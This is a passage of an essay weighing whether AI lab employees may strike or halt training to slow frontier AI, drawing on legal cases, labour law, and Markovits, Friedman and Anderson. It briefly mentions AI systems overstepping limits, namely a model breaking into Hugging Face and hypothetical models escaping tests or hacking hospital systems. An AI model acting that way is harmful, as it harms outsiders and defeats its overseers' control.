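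Some lab employees are probably under such pressure. A researcher who refuses to work may lose her job and millions of dollars in unvested shares, so she needs less urging towards caution than someone who risks nothing. But Ellsberg's example gives her case only limited support, because he gave the public information and left the decision about the war to others, while a halt takes a decision away from others.

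### Speeding up alone

The paper's model applies equally whether the unilateral act is starting something or stopping it. Which act has the problem depends on how many people each outcome requires. If a training run needs all five engineers, any one of them can stop it. In the field as a whole, though, any lab near the frontier can push it forward, and progress there stops only if every such lab stops.

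Suppose there are five labs, and building more capable systems would be a mistake. If each lab has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. If halting would be the mistake instead, and each lab has the same chance of making it, there is only a one in 100,000 chance that all five halt and the field stops. So across the whole field the unilateralist's curse favours speed, even if every lab is trying to do what is best for the world. Commercial rivalry makes this worse.

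The labs have described much the same problem. The July petition says that every company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Anthropic's 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, warned that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. One company's haste can therefore weaken another's safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive acknowledges that his company has this effect on others, since "being ahead also accelerates the field".

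These statements are convenient for the companies, because a lab that cannot slow down alone has an excuse not to try. But executives at OpenAI and Anthropic ordered short pauses in 2026, so a lab can evidently slow down by itself for a few weeks. It is more plausible that no lab can slow the whole field for long.

Nobody outside the labs agreed to the risks of going faster. If a halt by employees is objectionable because others didn't agree to it, a decision to speed up is open to the same objection, and executives can't avoid it by calling their present course normal. But one unilateral act doesn't automatically justify another. For example, a man whose neighbour plays loud music all night may complain or stop lending him speakers, but he may not cut off the whole street's electricity.

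### Whether stopping is different from continuing

Many philosophers think harming people differs morally from failing to help them, a difference the mathematics leaves out. Philippa Foot argued in 1967 that the duty not to injure people is generally stronger than the duty to help them. On her view, a lab whose model injures patients by breaking into a hospital's computers usually does something more serious than a lab that builds nothing and so fails to help people whom a better model might have cured. Someone who judges actions only by their results would reject the distinction and count the deaths on each side.

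Foot's distinction favours employees who withdraw their own labour over those who stop everyone else's. A person who blocks an ambulance does something worse than a volunteer driver who fails to help by giving up her shifts. A strike that a lab can't work around is somewhere between the two, since the strikers withdraw only their own help but want the work to stop.

A simpler reason to prefer stopping seems to be that it is easier to reverse. Staff who walk out can return a few days later. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), people who have copied them can keep using the model whatever the company later decides. Even an unreleased model can do irreversible damage. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

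Bostrom and colleagues agree that the curse is milder when people can undo the action. Railways let any passenger pull the emergency brake, although some will pull it wrongly, because a false alarm delays the train by minutes and a missed emergency can kill people. Suppose the five engineers are as likely to judge correctly as before, and a halt is needed one time in ten. Letting any one of them impose it is then better than requiring three to agree if failing to make a needed halt is at least 12 times as bad as making a mistaken one. That condition is easy to meet when the halt means stopping a test overnight while colleagues check whether a model has escaped. It is far from obvious that a two-year halt would meet it, so a long halt should need much wider agreement than a short one.

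A pause is also only partly reversible. Work can resume, but some people will have died in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later. He also fears that authoritarian states could build powerful AI first, and a country that lost its lead that way might never regain it.

Halts can also outlast the reasons for them. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations sooner. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that air pollution from the fossil fuels burned instead was killing about 1,100 more people a year. Few of those people could have known that the decision had harmed them, and dismantled reactors are very hard to bring back.

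The fact that a pause can end is a weak defence of it unless people use the time well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from current models. If he is right, employees who halt training should continue the safety research and be able to say what they expect to learn from it.

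### A slowdown at one lab

Suppose lab A would finish a new model in March and lab B would finish an equally capable one in May. If A's staff delay their model by six weeks, the world gets such a model six weeks later. If they delay it by a year, B's model still arrives in May, so the world waits only two extra months. Unless its rivals slow down too, a lab can delay the frontier by no more than its lead, and a lab that is behind can't delay it at all.

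American frontier labs usually trail one another by a few months at most, and they seldom lead Chinese models by more than 6–12 months, according to Amodei's November essay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A halt at the leading lab would therefore gain a few months at best, and a halt at every American lab perhaps a year. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and so would probably need an international agreement. He still wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious.

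A halt at the leading lab might slow its rivals by making them feel less need to hurry. They may equally take its customers, investors and best researchers, and move faster. They would also have to believe that the halt was real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the six-week delay it announced in November 2026, because only the company knew the original date. Employees could help confirm a halt, since they would know whether the work had stopped. But smaller-scale research can continue during a halt and make up part of the lost time, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports it did at Anthropic.

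All this makes it harder for employees at one lab to claim that they are acting for everyone. They have stopped adding to the danger themselves, but if B takes the lead, they have mostly changed whose model arrives first, and people outside the labs face B's risks instead of A's. Those people could be worse off, because the most worried staff may well work at the more careful companies. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits chose it for its responsible practices. If such people strike and the staff of a less careful rival don't, that rival may take the lead.

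Employees can avoid a unilateral slowdown by acting together across labs, although a joint halt depends more heavily on their not all making the same mistake. Competition law is also a problem for companies that want to slow down jointly, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight. Employees at one lab could still promise to stop only if their counterparts elsewhere did the same, as in Scott Alexander's example of the looped transformer. They would then have a better claim to be slowing the whole field, and if the others refused, they would not have given up their own lab's lead.

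## Would it bypass elected government?

Staff who think no single lab can slow the field can ask a government to act for everyone. More than a thousand of them did so on 28 July 2026, in the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They added that the world might need more time, but that nobody yet had the tools to slow the whole field. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

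### What the signatories wanted

The signatories' letter was only about making a slowdown possible, and it didn't ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, said they didn't want a pause. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) quotes one signatory, Dean Ball of OpenAI, who didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold) reports that the signatories urged the government to slow AI down. Some of them did want that, but the letter didn't ask for it. The letter also didn't specify what should trigger a slowdown, who would order it, or what staff would do if the government refused to help.

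Many of the best-known signatories were bosses, including Dario Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, while Meta declined to comment. Soon after publication, Andrew Trask counted 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, according to figures reproduced by thezvi. Trask used LinkedIn's staff numbers to calculate that 4% of these companies' staff had signed, about half of Jasmine Wang's estimate. His figure is probably too low, because LinkedIn listed more than 10,000 people at OpenAI, well above the company's target for the end of the year.

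The organisers don't explain on the petition's website how they checked that people worked where they claimed to. An OpenAI employee known online as roon says he signed under his real name but the organisers listed him as roon, so somebody evidently looked at individual entries. Anthropic confirmed its chief executive's signature. A few false names among the less prominent signatories would be harder to detect but wouldn't change much.

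### Why a petition is easier to defend

A petition leaves the decision with the government. The First Amendment gives everyone in the United States the same right to petition, and a president who ignores a petition risks little more than criticism. The signatories claimed no authority over the pace and asked people who might have it to prepare to use it. By contrast, staff who jointly refuse to build a model, intending to hold out until the company cancels it, leave officials with much less to decide.

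Petitions can still be unfair. A thousand lab employees joined by their chief executives will get more attention in Washington than a thousand nurses. OpenAI also helped shape the wording, so a sceptical official could reasonably treat the statement as industry lobbying. But she can also ask the nurses what they think and decide not to act.

President Trump came close to turning the request down. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). He and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that AI needed safety measures, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). But that agreement falls far short of a joint effort to build the means of slowing down.

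### The case against overriding a government

A country can't have both a fast and a slow pace of AI development, so its people need a common decision even though they disagree. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron calls this combination of need and disagreement the "circumstances of politics". Elections produce a decision by giving all adults one vote each, whatever their technical expertise. The losers have a reason to accept the result, because they had the same say as everyone else and can try again. A researcher who votes, loses and then helps to stop the work anyway in effect gets a second say, with far more influence than anyone else's vote.

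This argument doesn't require a high opinion of Congress, whose members may be slow, badly informed and too influenced by the industry's money. People who control ports, power stations or payment systems could cite the same faults to justify bypassing it, and many of them want things that lab employees would hate.

In May 1974, Protestant workers in Northern Ireland went on strike against a new government in which Protestant and Catholic parties shared power. Power workers cut the electricity supply, while paramilitaries blocked roads and intimidated people who tried to work. The government collapsed within two weeks. The strikers could point to public support, since candidates who opposed the arrangement had won 11 of Northern Ireland's 12 seats at Westminster that February. The strike is a test case for the view that scarce skills and a sympathetic majority entitle AI researchers to overrule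 a government, because the power workers could claim both.

The employees' best reply is that governments leave most choices about work to private citizens. No American law requires anyone to make a more capable model. If elected officials have decided nothing about the pace, a refusal does not seem to override any decision of theirs. Officials have a stronger complaint when they have made a decision and need a company's help to carry it out, as they did in two disputes over military AI.

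### Project Maven and Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to develop software to pick out objects in drone footage. In their 2018 letter, Google employees asked their chief executive to cancel the company's part in it and to promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. Robert Work, who had established the project as deputy defence secretary, replied that the software might save Americans, allies or civilians from attack. He also criticised Google for running an AI centre in China while its staff objected to helping their own armed forces. The employees' protest led Google to let its contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, and American military policy stayed much the same.

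The dispute with Anthropic began with executives. In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running on classified networks, refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 27 February to agree. Officials threatened to label it a "supply chain risk", which could drive away other customers, or to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

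Amodei answered that Anthropic could not in good conscience agree. He accepted that military decisions belong to the government and offered to help it move to another supplier. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their leaders to refuse the same two uses. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations and announced that he would apply the label. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

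Anthropic sued, and more than 30 OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees filed a brief in support. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for Anthropic's public stance. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

Hegseth was right that a private company shouldn't have a veto over military operations, but Anthropic hadn't claimed one. It had declined to supply two things and left the Pentagon free to buy them from other companies. The employees' letter raises a harder problem, because if every frontier lab had held to the same limits, the Pentagon might have had no other supplier. Together, the labs would have been in the same position as Ana, the only driver in the shared house, and Hegseth's complaint would have been much closer to the truth.

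Both disputes were about how the government could use AI, rather than how fast AI should develop. Elected officials are responsible for defence, and they had decided that they wanted these tools. They had made no comparable decision about how fast the labs should improve their models, so staff who slow research would override less of what officials had decided. But a slowdown across the field would affect every use at once, including ones that voters want, and no other supplier could make up for it. The most useful lesson for a dispute over pace is to ask whether the government could still get what it wanted without the people who refuse.

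### Washington in late 2026

How much employees override the government by refusing to do the work also depends on what the government has decided. It may have taken no action, considered a slowdown and declined to require one, or ordered the work to continue. In late 2026, Congress had not acted and the president had declined to require a slowdown.

On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Garekar explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI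 slowdown* (2026) that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible.

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team test the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord isn't a law and provides for no government-appointed auditor. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to iDNES.cz, by early December the companies had promised to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the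 year, and the committee was due to meet by 31 January. Trump still maintained that nobody could slow AI down.

Trump had rejected a general requirement to slow down, but his administration had already restricted particular models. Nolan recounts that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. So Trump's officials were willing to hold back a model they thought dangerous.

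Congress spent the autumn mostly absent. The House had one week of business left in September before it broke for the midterm elections, and some Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). He had already said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed. Three bills would have given the government some control over the pace or required companies to be able to stop their systems:

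| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan (Democrat), Jay Obernolte (Republican) | Require audits, and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Trahan was rewriting it, and Obernolte hadn't accepted her changes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require companies to be able to suspend or shut down advanced systems | Introduced in July |
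| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence, and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department has staff and rules | In committee in both chambers |

The Sanders bill would impose a drastic pause, during which nobody could train or modify a system that had used at least 10²⁵ computing operations in training, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Employees at the labs helped to promote the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed it by name, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). They wanted much more than the July petition had requested, but their method was just as easy to defend,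 because Congress could still reject the bill.

Democrats then won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). It is hard to call the subject neglected, but this isn't a vote for a slowdown, since many people may have been thinking of their electricity bills.

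Obernolte hoped to get a summer AI bill through the House before the new Congress met, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The new Congress was due to meet on 3 January 2027. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement and let states keep stricter laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

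Trump might still veto whatever Congress passed. Before the election, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, though Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, thinks he might have to reconsider on AI because both parties support some action. In IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026), the conservative commentator Bill O'Reilly said he would be surprised by a veto. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

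### What staff may do in each situation

If the government hasn't acted, a joint refusal doesn't override any public decision. The strikers still affect outsiders and may be wrong about the danger, but it isn't fair to accuse them of defying voters. They should tell legislators what they know and be ready to end the refusal when the legislature takes the matter up. They also need to be honest about why the legislature hasn't acted. Members of Congress may have been busy, or they may have looked at the companies' plans and seen nothing that needed a law.

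If the government has declined to require a slowdown, it hasn't forbidden one, just as a council that votes against banning Sunday trading doesn't oblige shops to open on Sundays. Employees at one lab may still refuse work they object to and press their managers to slow down. Trump's accord gives them some support, because he left the companies to police themselves and staff are part of a company, though he presumably had the executives in mind. A joint refusal at all the leading labs would be different, because it would bring about the national slowdown that the president had rejected. The strikers couldn't describe that as one company's private choice, and they would have to explain why his decision shouldn't stand.

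No government had ordered a lab to keep developing AI by December 2026, but the threat against Anthropic suggests how one might try. The order would have to be lawful. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. But Congress can grant such powers, and one it granted in the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 would suit this situation quite well. The president can ask a court to suspend, for up to 80 days, a strike that endangers national health or safety. Under the Act, however, nobody has to work without their consent, so an individual may still quit.

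This division seems roughly right for a lab too. An elected government may stop staff from closing off an option for the whole country, but it shouldn't force any particular person to train a model. Staff who jointly defy a lawful order need the kind of justification that civil disobedience requires.

One such justification relies on rights that no majority may violate. The American legal scholar Daniel Markovits calls this "liberal disobedience" in *Democratic Disobedience* (2005), and his main example is the civil rights movement. Black Americans who broke segregation laws didn't need white voters to agree with them. A researcher could similarly argue that no government may expose everyone to a serious chance of death, especially people abroad who can't vote it out. But Markovits thinks that stationing nuclear missiles in Europe in the 1980s probably fell within a democratic government's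 authority, even if it was reckless. A president who pressed on with AI to stay ahead of China could make the same defense. The researcher's point about foreigners is still a good one, but it applies to the missiles too.

### Markovits on forcing a question back into politics

Markovits's own theory, which doesn't depend on rights, starts from the question of why people who lose a vote should accept the result. He argues that they can come to see the decision as partly their own if they took part in a real argument about it. To have such arguments, a country needs parties, newspapers and legislatures that take questions up.

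These institutions also have to resist change, because they couldn't function if every question stayed open. Markovits compares them to a person who makes a plan and doesn't reconsider it every morning. This is useful, but she will sometimes stick to the plan after her reasons for it have gone. Democracies, too, sometimes continue a policy that citizens never properly engaged with and that the usual channels keep from coming up. Markovits calls this a "democratic deficit" and argues that when lawful methods can't correct it, breaking the law may serve democracy by forcing people to reconsider the policy.

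He limits the argument in several ways:

- Losing isn't enough. Even if most citizens want a change and don't get it, that alone doesn't show a deficit.
- The typical case is a proposal with significant support that no major party adopts, the mainstream press ignores and lawful protest fails to advance.
- Protesters may use some coercion to make a society reconsider, but they may not use it to dictate the answer.
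- Their justification expires once the society has reconsidered, even if it reaffirms the policy they hate.

His examples show how little such protesters may achieve. In the early 1960s the leaders of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament rejected civil disobedience because they thought it undemocratic for a minority to force its view on the government. Markovits thinks this was a mistake, because the public had never really debated nuclear weapons. The campaign accepted civil disobedience in the 1980s. Labour adopted the campaign's policy for the 1983 election and lost badly, and the missiles arrived anyway. Markovits still counts this as a kind of success, because the government now had to defend its policy in public.

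Markovits was writing about people who break the law, whereas a strike at a lab might only breach a contract, so the strikers need less justification than his protesters do. But his rule about coercion still matters, because a strike that stopped frontier development would impose the slowdown during the debate it started.

By Markovits's criteria, the case for forcing the issue onto the political agenda was modest in mid-September 2026. Polls showed that majorities worried about the pace of AI development, but the president had dismissed the subject and the House was about to leave Washington. OpenAI had also left its employees' warnings out of a letter to Congress. Markovits gives secrecy considerable weight, and suggests that Daniel Ellsberg could have defended his leak by arguing that government secrecy was stopping Americans from reconsidering the Vietnam War. But the press covered AI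 constantly, and members of both parties had introduced bills. By December the case was weaker, because an election had been fought partly over AI and the winners were promising to legislate.

Employees could reply that the process had started but was too slow. If AI systems might soon improve themselves faster than people can follow, a Congress that debates until 2028 has in practice chosen fast development. Markovits doesn't consider this kind of deadline, but arguing from one is probably the best way to extend his theory to AI. At most, the argument supports a short interim pause that keeps the choice open, and the strikers would have to show that the deadline was real. Where secrecy is the obstacle, they should try disclosure first, since it can reopen the question without stopping anyone's work.

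### Who judges that the process has failed?

In practice, the protesters themselves judge whether there is a democratic deficit. Markovits admits that this judgment is imprecise, and says the same is true of deciding when a government has seriously violated people's rights. That is a fair point, but people who have just lost an argument are strongly tempted to believe nobody listened.

The strikers in Northern Ireland demanded new elections to the regional assembly, which was formally a demand for reconsideration, the kind Markovits allows. But the strike brought down the regional government, and ministers in London took over without holding the election, so the strikers had destroyed the arrangement they opposed rather than had it reconsidered. Markovits gives a clearer case of overreach, the British miners' strike of 1984–85. Its leader, Arthur Scargill, believed he could defeat a newly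 re-elected government by direct action, and he refused to hold a ballot even of his own members.

Lab employees can make their judgement easier to check by citing facts that outsiders can verify, such as whether a committee has held hearings or either chamber has voted. They can also ask colleagues who oppose a slowdown whether elected government has given the question a fair hearing. If those colleagues say it hasn't, their view is strong evidence, because they have no obvious reason to exaggerate.

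Suppose Congress passes a pause in 2027, Trump vetoes it, and the attempt to override him fails by five votes. Most legislators wanted the pause, and perhaps most voters did too. Lab staff would understandably be furious, but the political system would have considered the question and decided it under its usual rules. On Markovits's theory, the staff would have suffered a political defeat, and they couldn't honestly strike on the ground that nobody had listened.

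### What happens once it answers

Suppose instead that Congress holds hearings and votes against a pause. On Markovits's theory, employees must then end their joint refusal to train models. A researcher who still puts the chance of extinction above 10% can resign and campaign for a different Congress, but she may not keep her job and join others to nullify the vote.

Staff who want Congress to decide freely should end their refusal when the hearings open. If the labs are still idle when Congress votes, the companies and their customers will be losing more every week, and some members may support a pause just to get the strikers back. By returning to work that early, staff would give up their leverage before they know the result. Many would find that very hard if they thought a dangerous training run was about to begin.

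Staff who ask Congress to take up the pace of AI development may find a partial answer harder to accept than a defeat. Congress might pass Trahan's audits and incident reports without limiting the pace. The staff would then have got what they asked for, even if they had hoped for a pause. Engineers who want to go faster would also have to accept Congress's decision. If it required a slowdown, they could argue for repeal, but they couldn't keep training in secret, even if they thought voters had been frightened into a mistake.

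## Are executives and investors more entitled to decide?

As long as Congress sets no limit, executives decide the pace of AI development, using investors' money. Accusing employees of usurping this decision implies that it belongs to someone else, most obviously the executives who make it now. Executives can claim this authority because shareholders own the company and elect the directors who appoint them. Employees also agreed to work under those executives when they took the job. Directors owe legal duties to the shareholders, or to a mission the company has adopted, and the company may have to pay if its products hurt someone.

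Executives and investors have a strong claim to decide matters inside the company. A chief executive is entitled to cancel a researcher's favourite project, even if she thinks he is foolish to do it. The shareholders paid for the project, and she accepted a job in which somebody else chooses the projects.

People outside the company never accepted this. In the 1860s John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir on land he had permission to use. The water burst through disused mine shafts underneath and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. The House of Lords held in 1868 that Rylands had to pay for the damage, although he hadn't been careless himself. His undisputed right to build the reservoir didn't include a right to flood Fletcher's mine.

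Being liable for harm doesn't give someone the right to risk it either. A man who can afford to replace his neighbour's window still may not throw stones at it. Compensation also requires a company that can pay and victims who survive.

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, and in a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. That rule would probably let some of Anthropic's staff sue, but almost certainly not an outsider such as a nurse in Manila.

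An AI company's mission to benefit humanity doesn't authorise it to decide for humanity. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, accept that these companies have a lot of influence because of their economic power and people's trust in their knowledge of AI. But no one has authorised them to decide for other people, and passing on citizens' concerns wouldn't give them that authority. A public body could grant it, much as the Geneva Conventions give the Red Cross a mandate to monitor humanitarian law. Erman and Furendal doubt that companies will ever get such a mandate, which usually goes to organisations with a recognised moral purpose.

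### Thirty-five cleaners in Brooklyn

Executives get their clearest legal support against employees from *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981). The U.S. Supreme Court's majority held that a cleaning and maintenance company had to bargain with a union over the effects on workers of ending a contract, but not over the decision to end it. In 1977 the company supplied about 35 workers to a Brooklyn nursing home, which covered their wages and paid a weekly fee of $250. The company was losing money and wanted $500. When it didn't get the increase, it ended the contract and dismissed the workers, who had voted for a union four months earlier. The union asked for a delay so that it could bargain, and the company refused.

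The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished three kinds of management decision. Choices about advertising, product design or financing affect staff only indirectly. Production quotas, work rules and the order of layoffs are almost entirely about the relationship between employer and staff. Closing part of a business falls between the two, because it eliminates jobs but depends on whether the business is profitable. For decisions with a large effect on jobs, the Court required bargaining only if its benefit to labour relations outweighed its burden on the business.

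American executives could probably refuse to bargain over what a lab's next model should be able to do, even with a recognised union, because that looks like a matter of product design. They might have more trouble refusing to bargain over a plan to replace researchers with AI systems. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court required a manufacturer to bargain before it handed its maintenance work to a contractor, whose staff would do the same work in the same plant. A lab that automated its research would also be giving the same work to a substitute. But the Court stressed that the manufacturer had made no new capital investment, whereas a lab might spend billions on chips.

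The ruling is narrow. The justices were deciding how to settle conflicts between managers and unions, and they observed that Congress had never expected union representatives to become equal partners in running a business. They didn't consider whether managers treat the public fairly. They also noted that the two sides may bargain about any legal subject if both want to. So although American law doesn't require executives to share the decision, a lab could sign a contract that gave its staff a veto over training runs.

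### Risks that customers don't bear

Defenders of executives can also appeal to the market. A column in Townhall, a conservative news site, argues that nobody elected the heads of AI companies and nobody should have. In its view, they answer to a government that regulates the effects of what they build, and to a "free market, which punishes bad risks and rewards useful ones". It adds that the public is bad at foreseeing the future, and that a society voting on every invention would soon stop inventing.

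For many decisions, this is a good argument. Around 300,000 businesses were using Anthropic's model Claude by late 2025, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. They could leave if it stopped being useful, and their choices reveal more about what a coding assistant should do than a referendum would. The market can also reward some kinds of safety. A bank has good reason to pay for a model that is less likely to leak its records.

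The threat of losing customers restrains a company much less when the harm would fall on others. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the customers paying for those models weren't the victims. They could have left in protest, but the product still worked for them.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can launch a model that will probably add $100 billion to its value, but has a 1% chance of doing $50 trillion of damage to outsiders. Shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected gain is 99% of $100 billion minus 1% of $1 trillion, or $89 billion. Outsiders' expected loss is $500 billion, of which the company would pay back $10 billion on average. Everyone who can vote at the shareholders' meeting should therefore support a launch that most of the world should oppose.

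In 1986, the American legal scholar Steven Shavell argued that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause, whom he called "judgment proof", have too little reason to take care. Compulsory insurance or safety rules can reduce the problem, but both normally require a government to act.

Competition can also put cautious companies at a disadvantage. In February 2026, Dario Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, wrote that staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Amodei has an interest in making Anthropic's safety work sound costly, but Sharma was leaving and had less reason to flatter the company.

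The Townhall column distinguishes legitimacy from competence. It argues that an economy needs competence, and it reserves democracy for deciding who holds power and how far that power reaches. But if AI becomes as powerful as the people building it expect, the pace of its development is partly a decision about who will hold power, which by the column's own reasoning should be made democratically.

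### Friedman's unelected officials

The economist Milton Friedman is the most famous defender of the view that executives should serve their shareholders. His argument also counts against executives who slow AI down for the good of the world.

In *A Friedman doctrine*, Friedman (1970) treats a corporate executive as the owners' employee. His job is to do what they want, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. If he spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify, he is spending other people's money. Shareholders get lower returns, customers pay higher prices, or staff earn less. Friedman compares this to a tax. The executive chooses whom to tax, how much to take and what to spend it on, so he is "simultaneously legislator, executive and jurist", although no voter chose him. Friedman thinks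 a political process should select executives if they are going to act as civil servants.

He also doubts that they would do the job well. An executive is presumably an expert in running his company, but being chosen for that job does not make him an expert on inflation or poverty.

Suppose Amodei delayed a model by a year purely to make the world safer, at a cost of billions of dollars. By Friedman's argument, Amodei would be taxing Anthropic's shareholders and customers for a public purpose. Employees who forced the same delay by striking would impose the same tax, and shareholders would not have chosen them, even indirectly. Friedman makes a similar complaint about activist shareholders who push a company to support social causes that other shareholders don't want to pay for.

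Friedman expected the objection that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics, which researchers raise when they fear that a dangerous training run is weeks away. He answered that people who argue this way have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and are trying to get undemocratically what they couldn't get democratically. That is a little unfair to employees in 2026, since polls suggested that most Americans already wanted a slower pace. But Friedman could reply that a poll isn't a law, and the employees would then need another reason for not waiting.

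Friedman does allow people to act on conscience by refusing to work for a particular company or leaving their jobs, because they are then spending their own time and not their employer's money. Jacob Coxon's resignation is therefore clearly acceptable by Friedman's standard.

Lab executives have their own defence, because Friedman accepts that owners may want something other than profit, as the founders of a hospital or school do. People who buy shares in a public benefit corporation know it has a purpose besides profit, and OpenAI once told investors it would be wise to think of their money as a donation. An executive who pauses for the sake of the mission may therefore be doing what the owners agreed to. This defence answers shareholders well, but it doesn't answer a customer who needed the delayed model and never agreed to put the mission first.

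Friedman didn't apply his argument to executives who speed up AI. He thought a company pursuing profit within the rules taxes nobody, because in an ideal market everyone who deals with it does so voluntarily. But a farmer in Iowa can't opt out of the risk that a model she has never used will escape and cause a disaster. If a company taxes her by charging more for a tractor to pay for cleaner air, it is hard to see why a company that endangers her life to raise shareholders' returns isn't taxing her too. Friedman accepted that some decisions have to be political, so he would have wanted legislators to deal with such cases. But until legislators write the rules, his advice to stay within them is of little use to an executive.

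### The company as a private government

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson examines executives' authority over their staff in *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government*, her Princeton lectures of March 2015, and argues that a company is a kind of government (Anderson, 2015). She uses "government" for any organised relation of power, including the one between a firm and its employees, according to the podcast page *Guest Elizabeth Anderson on Private Government (Part One)*. A government is "private" towards people if it treats them as having no business knowing or questioning what it does. A tyranny is private in this sense even though it runs a state.

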